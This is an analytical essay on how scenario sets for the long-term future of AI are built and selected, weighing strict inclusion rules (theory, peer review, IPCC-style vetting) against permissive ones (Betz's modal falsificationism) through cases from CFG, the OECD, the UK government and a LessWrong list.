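# How scenarios for the long-term future of AI are selected, and the trade-off between rigour and coverage

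## What a scenario set is and how it can go wrong

In planning, a scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, rather than a prediction. Governments, companies and research groups use scenarios to test their plans against futures they cannot predict, and in the last few years many have written them for advanced AI. They usually publish several together as a scenario set, or ensemble. A set's coverage is how much of the range of relevant futures it represents. Published AI sets often contain only four or five scenarios, while the number of futures that could be described is unlimited. The people who write these sets therefore have to choose which futures to include, and they disagree about how to do so.

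A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A scenario describes a possible future, and it can do so without a probability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, includes four scenarios and gives no probability for the one called "Progress Continues". In it, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. They work with considerable autonomy within bounds that humans set, but are still poor at learning continuously.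 An education ministry can ask how its training programmes would fare in such a world without first settling how likely that world is.

### Why AI planners took up scenarios

Herman Kahn usually gets the credit for the method. At RAND in the 1950s, he described possible futures for the US military in stories written as if by people living in those futures, and he called the stories scenarios. Pierre Wack brought the practice into corporate strategy at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. Many companies that had planned on a single forecast of steady growth took up scenarios after the oil shock of 1973 proved them wrong. Computing researchers adopted the method late. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade and found 21 that dealt mainly with AI, all but one from 2022 or later.

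AI planners had particular reason to want an alternative to forecasts, because forecasts about AI disagree so much. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey a year before. For the full automation of labour, a closely related milestone, the 2023 survey's median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81 per cent chance and another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

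More discussion does not reliably close such gaps. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, cites a tournament in which AI experts spent months debating the risk of extinction from AI with "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. The two groups' estimates did not converge.

Some decisions have to be made before people agree on how likely each scenario is. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials disagree about the odds of a war over Taiwan but make contingency plans anyway. Forecasts are still useful because, as Convergence Analysis concedes, most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and a planner who has to pick one will want to know which scenarios are more likely.

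### Possible, plausible and probable futures

The usual terms for sorting futures come from a diagram called the futures cone. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes a version in which the classes nest inside one another. A possible future might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to build a warp drive. A plausible future could happen given how people currently think the world works. A probable future is likely, usually because present trends lead there. Calling a future plausible is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it probable. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible, from a complete stall to AI that broadly surpasses humans, because there isn't enough evidence to discount any of them.

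Voros stresses that these are subjective judgements made at a particular moment, and that an idea can move between classes, as the Moon landing did when it went from preposterous to accomplished. AI scenarios can move just as far in months. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their "Progress Stalls" scenario capabilities level off at about that point. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task that an AI system can finish on its own about half the time. Its estimate for a leading model in December 2025 was nearly five hours. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). A plateau at some later level remained plausible, but capabilities had already passed the level at which the scenario had them stop.

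Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the causal model or the probabilities. An insurer pricing fire cover, by contrast, faces risk, which it can estimate more precisely with more data. Sarma and colleagues observe that disagreements about AI are partly over definitions, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. More of the same data would probably not resolve their disagreement.

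### How futures drop out of a set

Researchers follow roughly the same steps to produce a scenario set. They gather a candidate pool, which is all the scenarios they will consider, and apply inclusion criteria, the rules for which candidates enter the set. They then cut or merge the remaining scenarios until a reader can take them in, and write the narratives. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is a good example because its publisher, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), released an unusually full account of how the set was made.

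The CFG team listed 25 factors that might shape the course of AI and kept nine. These included whether AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding safety agreement. The team treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes. It then drafted each archetype year by year and revised the drafts with the help of 20 outside experts. This produced five scenarios, some with more than one ending.

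The team excluded possible futures throughout the process. A global recession and a public backlash against AI were among the 16 factors it cut because it saw them as upstream causes of other things. A narrative could still mention them, but no combination in the pool included them as factors. At the next step, the team dropped every case in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) are available and large-scale misuse does not follow. CFG says it excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable.

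Another of CFG's exclusions looks like a mistake. CFG ruled out, as contradictory, worlds without a safety agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those last two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but they can both be true if it is Chinese. By CFG's own definitions, the rule therefore removes coherent futures in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else.

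Cutting a scenario set to a readable number can distort it even when each scenario left in it is sound. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of FEMA, the US emergency agency, were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country needed.

Narratives also leave out possible futures, because a story has to specify details. CFG's first draft of an AI arms race scenario assumed that the rivalry would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that it might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team added a second ending. British planners included a pandemic among their scenarios but got the details wrong. Influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, Mengesha and colleagues note, but preparations did not anticipate a disease that people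 without symptoms could spread.

Some futures are excluded before scenarios are selected. Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that investment and progress in AI will continue. They acknowledge that a new "AI winter", a long slump in research, is plausible and would change the strategic picture, but they don't develop it. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years off, along with any that assessors rate below one in 100,000 years. Applying that threshold requires an estimate of likelihood, and under deep uncertainty there isn't a trustworthy one. The Government Office for Science leaves all intervention by the UK government out of its five scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. This is sensible for that purpose, but it means that none of the scenarios shows a British government responding. Besides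 these deliberate exclusions, scenario sets omit futures that nobody has thought of, which, as Voros remarks, can still happen.

### Four things that rigour can mean

The obvious remedy for arbitrary choices is more rigour, but people use that word for at least four properties. A scenario has theoretical grounding if it rests on a stated causal account of why its events would follow. It has passed peer review if independent experts checked the work before publication. It is internally consistent if no two parts of it contradict each other, which is a low bar because pure fiction can also meet it. The fourth property applies to the whole study rather than to a single scenario, and requires a documented procedure that another team could follow to arrive at a similar set.

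A scenario can do well on one of these and badly on another. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that started from 14 factors with 47 possible values between them, which allow 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts for forecasts on each factor, then used a computer to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. This procedure filters out implausible combinations, but the study has no independent theory of why one development should accompany another. The links come from the experts' forecasts, and Convergence Analysis warns that the four scenarios have only as much predictive value as those forecasts do.

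Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, by contrast, has causal assumptions that anyone can inspect and dispute, but it circulated online rather than in a journal. It estimates when AI will match human abilities by comparing the computing power available for training with estimates of what the brain uses. According to Sarma and colleagues, most of the literature on when human-level AI will arrive also circulated outside journals, yet they count the people who produced it among the deepest thinkers on the subject. A scenario built on Cotra's model would have theoretical grounding but would not meet a requirement for peer-reviewed sources.

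A documented method can still be hard to repeat. CFG wrote its steps down but declines to present them as a universally replicable method, because so many of them depended on the team's judgement. Mengesha and colleagues get closer to repeatability. They fix three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, including whether somebody intended the harm, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations within each class of threat. If several candidates fit the same combination, they take the most severe. Another team could repeat that sampling, but it would inherit the choice of dimensions. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some bias may be unavoidable and prefer to make it explicit. Documentation at least lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the problem with CFG's front-runner rule, which nobody could have spotted if CFG had not published the rule.

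### Two errors

A scenario set can go wrong by including a groundless scenario or by leaving out one that matters. A groundless scenario wastes effort and may lead to bad policy, but critics can see it and challenge it, whereas they are unlikely to notice a missing scenario until it happens.

When the number of places is fixed, guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. For example, suppose a study has room for five scenarios and has 15 candidates. Five candidates have solid evidence and ten have thin evidence. Of those ten, two describe futures that will matter and eight are groundless, but nobody can yet tell which are which. If the team chooses only solid candidates, it admits nothing groundless but misses both of the thinly supported futures that matter. If it gives two places to thin candidates picked at random, it has a 38 per cent chance of including at least one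 of the two important futures and a 98 per cent chance of including at least one groundless scenario. It also has to leave out two solid candidates. If all five places go to thin candidates picked at random, the chance of including at least one important future rises to 78 per cent, but on average four of the five scenarios are groundless.

The conflict arises because thin evidence is only a rough sign that a scenario is groundless. A better way to tell which thinly supported scenarios are groundless would reduce both errors, and so might a larger set, if readers could cope with it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which error to risk, and that decision depends partly on values. Cynthia Selin, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, calls scenarios "always selective and political".

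There are five views on how to choose scenarios. The strictest is that each scenario needs a stated theory and reviewed sources behind it, and the loosest is that every future should be included unless someone has ruled it out. Morphological analysis lists the possible states of several factors, forms every combination and removes those that contradict themselves. In scenario discovery, analysts run a model many times to find the conditions under which a plan fails, then use those conditions as the scenarios. Some authors instead work out a single future in detail, as the AI Futures Project did in AI 2027, so that readers can follow how each event leads to the next.

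## Admitting only scenarios with theory and reviewed sources

On a strict view, a scenario should be included only if it has a theoretical basis and its sources are peer-reviewed. Researchers who survey the AI literature apply parts of this rule, and climate researchers have applied a similar rule to thousands of scenarios. Some philosophers go further and would admit only futures that someone has shown to be possible.

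### The case for a strict rule

A stated mechanism gives critics something to test. In one scenario, AI systems take over most AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. If the scenario is only a story, a sceptic can do little except disbelieve it. If the writers explain that better AI systems do more research, which produces better systems still, a critic can ask what happens when chips or data run short, or whether each advance takes more work than the last. Sarma and colleagues point out that a growing share of automated research may only keep progress at its present pace. If AI systems do more and more of the research and progress doesn't speed up, the scenario loses much of its support.

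Checks before publication also catch errors that readers would probably miss, since few would trace every reference. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' own report, and the human team found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist.

Public bodies have a further reason to be strict, because they have to defend spending money and staff time on one scenario rather than another. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that calling a future plausible gives it a claim on political attention, and that AI companies gain from dramatic stories about their own technology. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a campaigning research group.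 If a published rule requires every scenario to have a mechanism and independent checks, officials can give the same answer to every group whose scenario is left out.

### What peer review let through

Bareis and colleagues examined how well peer-reviewed papers support their claims about AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They expected the journals to have rigorously scrutinised these papers, including the quality of their arguments. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that index journals meeting set standards, for work that mentioned either "rogue AI" or AI together with terms such as "human extinction". The search found 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. The team screened the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110. At least two of the three authors read each of these using a shared coding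 sheet, and they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81 papers.

Bareis and colleagues were disappointed by the arguments in those papers. A considerable proportion linked loss of control to AI becoming conscious or sentient, and the writers tended to assume that this would happen without showing how it could. Many papers moved from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, without defining it well. Numerical estimates were common and often had little support. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent and assumed that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or politics on which AI development depends. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries", problems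 it would be nice to have in place of present ones, than to plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise.

This is good evidence that a scenario can cite reviewed papers and still lack theoretical grounding. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the team gives no counts and mostly reports its findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion". The study also has no comparison group of unreviewed work, so peer review may have raised the standard, though not enough. Some of the faults are also matters of judgement. A philosopher examining one step in an argument may reasonably leave out the supply of chips, but someone building a whole scenario on that argument should not.

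Reviewers miss plain factual errors too. Bareis and colleagues' own paper passed review although it attributes the computer breakthrough at the board game Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German AI company, instead of DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

The databases also left out a great deal. An earlier review by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate, and a search of indexed journals catches few of those. Bareis and colleagues found only a handful of critical papers among the 81. One of them compared out-of-control AI to a market economy that already pursues returns on capital at people's expense. The team suspects that most critics publish in places that the two databases do not cover. If so, the filter excluded many of the people best placed to challenge the poorly supported claims it admitted.

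### What a rule about format removes

A rule about publication type is easier to apply than a judgement about theory, and the sources it excludes are easier to count. Barnett and colleagues accepted only full research articles in English from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. Their search produced 555 records, and they removed 167 (30 per cent) that were not full articles. Most of these were extended abstracts or reports of work in progress, and some were proposals for workshops and panels.

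Barnett and colleagues write that many of the excluded extended abstracts would have been relevant. They add that scenario building suits early, exploratory work, so these abstracts might have shown more about how researchers use scenarios at the start of a risk assessment. People tend to publish new ideas in short formats first, so a rule against short formats removes new ideas more often than established ones.

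Searching a single library also excluded scenario work in social science, futures studies, ethics and law. The library did not yet hold the 2024 proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, so Barnett and colleagues searched those by hand and found four more records, two of which ended up among their final 59 papers. They were selecting studies rather than scenarios, but a planning team that takes its candidate scenarios from reviewed literature would have the same gaps.

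### Scoring the scenarios themselves

A team can also apply strict criteria directly to each scenario. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, did this with 15 scenarios written to test where the published policies of five Western Australian universities stop giving a usable answer. The scenarios come in groups of three, and the AI system acts more independently at each step. In one group, a student first uses AI to help draft an assignment, then delegates the assignment to it, and finally has it complete a whole semester's assessment.

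Poudyal compiled evidence about AI capabilities from 27 sources and wrote a card for each scenario. Each card received a score of 0, 1 or 2 on eight criteria, including its evidence base, plausibility and relevance to higher education. To pass, a card needed at least 12 of the 16 points and no zeros. The ban on zeros means that a scenario's relevance cannot make up for having no evidence. A card with weak evidence could still pass, since a 1 for evidence and full marks on the other criteria would give it 15 points.

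Every card that Poudyal kept scored 15 or 16 out of 16. These scores could result from 15 excellent scenarios, from scenarios written to fit the criteria, or from generous marking. One person wrote the cards and coded the results, without a second coder. A pass mark of 13, 14 or 15 would have admitted all the retained cards. Poudyal accepts that the scores establish only that the scenarios conform to the protocol, and do not validate them externally or as predictions.

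A better test would be to add some deliberately weak scenarios and have an outsider score them all without knowing which were weak. If the weak ones also scored 15, the screen would be useless. This matters for Poudyal's results, in which 55 of the 75 pairings of a university with a scenario had no complete route to an accountable decision, including all 25 in which the AI system acted with the most autonomy. Poudyal describes those 25 cases as stress conditions, not forecasts. How urgently a university should respond to them depends on how plausible they are, which the scores cannot establish.

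### The climate panel's database

Climate research offers the largest example of the strict approach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, collected emissions scenarios for its Sixth Assessment Report through an open call that ran from September 2019 to July 2021. According to IIASA (2022), the research institute that hosts the resulting database, a journal had to have accepted each scenario after peer review by 11 October 2021. The only alternative was for the scenario to appear by that date in a report that the IPCC judged eligible.

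The scenarios also had to come from quantitative models, which gave them a form of theoretical grounding. The IPCC's *Annex III* explains that many come from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate in one set of equations. Some of these models search for the cheapest way to meet a constraint, such as a limit on total carbon emissions. A critic can look up a model's assumption about the price of solar power, change it and see how the result changes.

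The next step, which climate modellers call vetting, was to check the scenarios against the past. For scenarios with global data, IPCC authors compared key figures, mostly on emissions and energy, with reasonable ranges for a recent baseline period. According to the IAMC, a consortium of modelling teams, a model that starts with the wrong carbon dioxide emissions probably also misjudges how much the world can still emit and how much effort it will take to reach net zero.

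The consortium's current criteria, which are newer than the Sixth Assessment Report, include a limit of 20 per cent on how far a scenario can differ from the true figure in either direction. If the true figure for 2015 were 35 billion tonnes, for example, a scenario would fail with anything below 28 or above 42. To allow for the pandemic, the IAMC considers both the actual figure for 2020 and the average for 2018 to 2022, and uses whichever is more favourable to the scenario. It separately flags possible feasibility problems, such as an implausible amount of new hydropower.

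Modelling teams submitted 2,266 global scenarios, of which roughly 1,700 passed the historical check and 1,202 also met further criteria for assessing their effects on the climate (Kikstra 2022). The whole database has 3,131 scenarios because it also includes national and sectoral ones.

Policymakers are unlikely to read 1,202 scenarios, so IPCC authors also picked a few to illustrate the main choices. IIASA lists seven of these illustrative pathways and two variants. The IPCC authors wanted them to differ in the ambition and timing of climate policy, the mix of technologies and the attention paid to sustainable development. Strict criteria had removed a little under half of the global submissions, but the cut from 1,202 to seven depended on the authors' judgement about which themes mattered.

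The historical check is limited because a scenario can match the emissions of 2015 and still go badly wrong by 2050. Critics have since called some climate scenarios implausible and found others missing. The criteria also do not ensure coverage, since most of the scenarios came from projects in which several teams ran similar exercises on different models. In the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration*, the organisers of a successor database call it an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it holds whatever modelling teams chose to submit. Some assumptions appear often only because they were conventional at the time, so the number of scenarios that share an assumption is a poor measure of how well supported it is.

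AI planners could still borrow the historical check, which takes little work and needs no agreement about theory. They would compare each scenario's starting point with the latest data before publication and at intervals afterwards. By February 2026, such a check would have shown that capabilities had already passed the plateau in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario.

### Most AI forecasting appears outside journals

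Requiring peer-reviewed sources would exclude much of the best-known work on the future of AI, including Cotra's Biological Anchors model and Tom Davidson's model of how automated AI research could speed up progress, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Both models state their assumptions in far more detail than many reviewed papers do. The requirements for theory and peer review therefore conflict, because the second excludes some of the scenarios with the most explicit theory.

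Defenders of strictness can reply that checking a forecast matters more than publishing it in a journal. Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models, look for coding errors or see how the results change under other assumptions. They propose funding outside teams to rerun models such as Cotra's and vary the main inputs, including how much developers will spend and how quickly algorithms improve. Other researchers would build rival models with a different structure, to find out whether forecasts agree because the evidence is good or because everyone made the same assumption. "Red teams" would look for circumstances in which each forecast fails, and a public record would list the assumptions of the leading models side by side. Sarma and colleagues also want the institutions doing this work to be independent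 of the companies whose future they predict.

For a few important models, this would be a more demanding check than ordinary peer review, in which reviewers seldom rerun the work. It could show whether a scenario's conclusions follow from its assumptions and which assumptions matter most, but not whether the assumptions are true. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. The work would also take years to organise, and Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their proposals will come too late to help if AGI arrives as soon as some forecasters expect.

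### Review is slow and AI changes quickly

The effect of delay can be estimated roughly. METR's measure of task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. At that rate, task length grows about 15-fold in a year, so a scenario that relies on year-old evidence starts from a task length about one fifteenth of the current one.

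The calculation uses only two dates, and the Government Office for Science warns that success on software tasks does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues cite a slower rate, a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Even at that rate, a year's delay means a little more than a threefold change, enough to make a scenario's starting point out of date.

Real delays are often longer than a year, but peer review accounts for only part of them. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, submitted their article in August 2025, had it accepted in November and published it in January 2026. Review took about three of those 16 months. On the faster estimate, AI systems' task length would have doubled once during the review and about five times over the whole period. Governments can be slow as well. British officials developed their first set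 of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025, so both projects would have been out of date even without peer review.

A delay also harms some parts of a scenario more than others. New data can invalidate a scenario that depends on AI systems being unable to finish a day's work alone. If a scenario depends on rival governments cutting back on safety because each fears falling behind, the same data may change the dates but not the mechanism. A team can have the mechanism reviewed carefully and update the numbers just before publication.

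Preprints with open review can also save time. Researchers post a paper before a journal accepts it, and critics comment publicly. The 2023 survey of AI researchers appeared in a journal only in October 2025, but planners could read the preprint from January 2024. Cotra's model has attracted detailed public criticism of its central assumptions, and a selection rule could count such criticism as review.

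Open review is voluntary, so obscure drafts attract fewer critics than famous ones and may attract none. A lack of comments does not mean that experts have read a paper and found nothing wrong. A rule that admits preprints would therefore have to require actual reviews, which the scenario team might need to commission.

Climate researchers have already loosened their procedure. According to the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, which invites submissions for the next assessment report, organisers may pass unpublished scenarios to IPCC authors early. The organisers will not exclude any scenario from the database, although IPCC authors may mark some as "not fit-for-purpose" for parts of the report. Scenarios need some documentation before they go public, and those meant for quantitative assessment should come from a formal model. This keeps the checks but applies most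 of them when scenarios are used rather than when they are submitted, so a reader can see a scenario and its faults together.

### Theories cluster where models already exist

Requiring a theoretical basis favours futures that some discipline already knows how to model. The IPCC acknowledges that most general-equilibrium models in climate economics assume that prices adjust until supply meets demand. Other models calculate today's actions as if the future were fully known, but real governments and companies lack that knowledge. Financial panics and collapses of political trust are hard to represent in such models, so even plausible scenarios about them are less likely to reach the database.

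Reviewed work on AI risk has a similar bias. Bareis and colleagues found that computer scientists and engineers wrote most of it, and Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has a validated model of how technical capabilities turn into social change. Scenarios about fast-improving systems would therefore have more support under a strict rule than scenarios about a public backlash or a broken supply chain.

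Even on technical questions, reviewers may disagree about what counts as a good theory. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting resembles what the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers lack shared standards of evidence. One reviewer might reject a scenario of rapid progress because they think current methods will soon reach their limits, while another might reject a scenario of stagnation because those methods have kept working for years. Whether a scenario counted as theoretically grounded would then depend on who reviewed it.

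Organisers can ask for the kinds of scenario that are missing. The Scenario Compass Initiative specifically invites scenarios that depart from middle-of-the-road social and economic trends, and scenarios about equity and justice, but this helps only if somebody has a model that can produce them.

Another response is to review the scenarios instead of their sources, as the Government Office for Science did for its 2026 set. Its evidence includes METR's measurements, data from the research group Epoch AI, news reports and a company press release. A rule requiring reviewed sources would have excluded much of this evidence. The office then put the scenarios through expert workshops and peer review. Reviewers' comments on the framework led the team to treat the displacement of workers as a separate uncertainty from the adoption of AI, because AI can spread widely without replacing many people.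 Two of the published scenarios follow the same broad path for capabilities, but in one AI mostly assists workers and many new jobs appear, while in the other it displaces a large share of office workers by 2030.

This kind of review can therefore improve coverage as well as remove mistakes, and it lets people with practical knowledge supply mechanisms that no journal has published. How well it works depends heavily on who the reviewers are. If they all come from AI research, they are likely to overlook the same political and economic conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing from the journals.

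## Admitting every future that has not been ruled out

Strict criteria exclude a future that nobody has studied, even if it could easily happen. The opposite policy is to include every future that nobody has ruled out. Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worked out the logic of both policies for climate scenarios, and the same logic applies to AI.

### Two rules for deciding what is possible

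*What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) begins with systems such as the global climate, for which nobody can give reliable probabilities. Forecasters can then say only which outcomes are possible, so they need a rule for deciding which ones are. In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Katzav (2023) says that Betz counts a future as possible if it is logically consistent with what people know.

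Planners can apply this definition strictly or permissively. The strict rule, which Betz calls modal inductivism, admits a future only if someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge. The permissive rule, modal falsificationism, admits a future unless someone has shown that it contradicts existing knowledge. On her blog, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) describes the permissive rule as a two-step procedure. Planners first invent as many futures as they can, by any method, then test them and discard the impossible ones.

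The strict and permissive rules give different results only for futures that nobody has tested. For example, someone might propose a future in which the world's central banks all take advice from similar AI systems, react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. If no economist has examined the idea, the strict rule excludes this future and the permissive rule includes it, even though the evidence is the same.

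The choice of rule therefore decides who bears the burden of proof. As Curry (2019) explains, it falls on whoever says that a future is possible when scenarios need confirmation, and on whoever denies this when they need refutation. If nobody does the work, the side with the burden loses by default. Under the strict rule, a neglected future may stay neglected because planners have no scenario to prompt them to study it. Under the permissive rule, anyone can spend a few minutes writing a one-paragraph scenario that takes critics weeks to refute.

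Neither rule can admit a future that nobody has described. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose safety assessors argued that no consistent physical theory allows stable microscopic black holes that swallow matter. Betz presumes the collider is safe, but points out that the argument covers only the theories physicists had thought of. The permissive rule likewise depends on how much imagination goes into its first step.

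### Why Betz rejects the strict rule

In its third assessment report, published in 2001, the IPCC based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on simulations. The climate models left out a key cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets, and researchers already knew this. The IPCC was treating something nobody had shown to be possible as impossible, a mistake Betz calls the verificationist fallacy. It has since added upper limits that do not come only from the models.

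The strict rule is also harder to satisfy than it looks. For a model run to show that a future is possible, the model's assumptions, parameters and starting conditions must together be consistent with current knowledge. Climate, energy and economic models all contain simplifications that their builders know to be false. So on Betz's view, most scenarios in the IPCC's database have not met the strict standard, even though they came from formal models and passed peer review. Cotra's Biological Anchors model would have the same problem, because it also simplifies.

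Betz regards the choice between the two rules as a dilemma and proposes to escape it with more precise terms. In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) argues that scientists should stop labelling futures simply as "possible" and could instead separate verified possibilities from merely proposed ones. Betz (2016) explains in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that verifying a possibility means showing that it is consistent with existing knowledge, which is far short of showing that it will happen.

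With such labels, an AI planner could include the central-bank scenario and mark it as untested. This would partly answer Bareis and colleagues' worry that calling a future plausible gives it a claim on political attention. But labels don't shorten the list of scenarios, and they complicate decisions. A government preparing for the worst case would have to choose between the worst verified case and the worst proposed one. Betz accepts that the labels call standard decision rules into question.

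### The case for breadth

People who favour the permissive rule argue that new technology makes it unusually hard to prove that an outcome is possible. Curry ranks outcomes by how well supported their possibility is, and puts those that have already happened under comparable conditions near the top. AI that surpasses people at most tasks has no comparable precedent, so futures that involve it can seldom get this kind of support. Intuition is a poor substitute because AI researchers have often been wrong about which tasks would be easy or hard for machines, as Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*.

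They also argue that ignoring a real catastrophe could do far more harm than studying a groundless scenario. Betz made a legal version of this argument in an earlier paper, *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*. The UN's climate convention contains a precautionary principle, which roughly requires governments to act against serious harm before they are certain of it. The IPCC's method in 2001 left out catastrophic futures because nobody had proved them possible, and Betz argued that this omission seemed to violate the convention.

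Curry, who is "no fan" of the precautionary principle, still finds Betz's conclusion compelling. She adds that other ways of deciding under deep uncertainty also need a "barely feasible" worst case. But the argument from stakes is narrower than the permissive rule, because it is a reason to include unproven catastrophes, and perhaps unproven opportunities of similar size, but not every harmless future someone can imagine.

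The third argument is that imagining more futures makes surprises less likely. Avin surveyed the tools for doing this and holds that none can reliably predict the future of AI. They can still widen the range of futures people consider and give people a common language for discussing which ones to aim for or avoid.

### Tools for imagining more futures

Fiction offers the widest range of futures, but Avin identifies several pressures that distort it. Writers have to entertain, and an entertaining future may not be useful for planning. AI is easier to portray as a robot than as an algorithm or a network, so writers give too little attention to AI without a body. The most popular works also crowd out less familiar perspectives, and few readers hold novelists responsible for misleading them about the future. A planner who takes scenarios from famous films will therefore get many that resemble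 each other.

Books by experts have better arguments, since the writers' reputations are at stake, but Avin finds that their predictions tend to fare poorly. An economist and a computer scientist each see only part of the subject, and trends can shift or end in ways that neither expects. Surveys combine many experts' opinions but don't show the reasons behind them, and all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Studies that bring several disciplines together can correct for partial views, but they stay narrow if they include too few people or topics and become unmanageable if they include too many.

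Avin considers workshops, scenario exercises and role plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic, draw on data and combine several fields. In a role play, people act as decision-makers and have to respond to one another, which can bring out reactions that a single writer would miss. Avin's survey led to one such exercise, Intelligence Rising.

These tools should also help with what the biologist Drew Endy calls "the half pipe of doom", in which discussion of a technology swings between utopia and catastrophe. Avin wants more attention to the futures in between. This is a stricter aim than collecting more scenarios, because a long list can still consist mostly of extremes.

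### A list with a low entry requirement

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, comes close to applying the permissive rule. Its author listed futures, each described in a few sentences, and invited readers to propose others. A proposal qualifies if it does not substantially overlap with an existing entry and the author estimates its probability at 0.01 per cent or more.

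The list has 73 entries in eight categories, ranging from a treaty that limits computing power to aliens who melt every computer just before AGI arrives. In 22 entries, nobody builds AGI because people prevent it, die out first or take a different path, or because of stranger factors. The other 51 include AGI. People die in eight of these, survive in fairly normal circumstances in 23, and become very different kinds of humans in 11. In the remaining nine, AI reshapes the universe according to somebody's values.

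A list like this can loosen fixed expectations, and one reader recommended it as an exercise for anyone who puts a very high probability on a single future. But the number of entries is a poor measure of coverage. Two of the eight futures in which AGI kills everyone differ only in whether the AI is conscious, which would not affect any plan to prevent them. Most entries also describe end states rather than how the world reaches them. Another reader called them stereotypes and suggested a messier future, in which AGI develops alongside human enhancement, regulatory struggles and economic disruption. A government would probably learn more from studying that transition than from most of the end states.

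The entry requirements depend heavily on judgement. When a reader proposed an AI that withdraws into some unknown part of physics, the author first said this was close enough to an existing entry, about an AI that leaves for a distant galaxy, but the list now has both. Whether a future meets the probability requirement also depends on how much detail it contains. If a future with a 1 per cent chance is split into 200 equally likely versions, each has a 0.005 per cent chance and none qualifies. A planner who applied the threshold to detailed scenarios one by one would therefore exclude almost all of them.

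### Two thresholds in different units

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment has a likelihood threshold as well as a two-year limit for emerging risks. That threshold is an annual rate, once in 100,000 years, whereas the LessWrong threshold is a total probability with no deadline.

If a risk has a constant chance of one in 100,000 (0.001 per cent) per year, its total chance is about 0.002 per cent over two years, 0.01 per cent over ten years and 0.1 per cent over a century. A risk exactly at the British threshold would therefore take ten years to reach the LessWrong one. Over the two years that the British assessment looks ahead, its threshold is five times lower than the LessWrong one.

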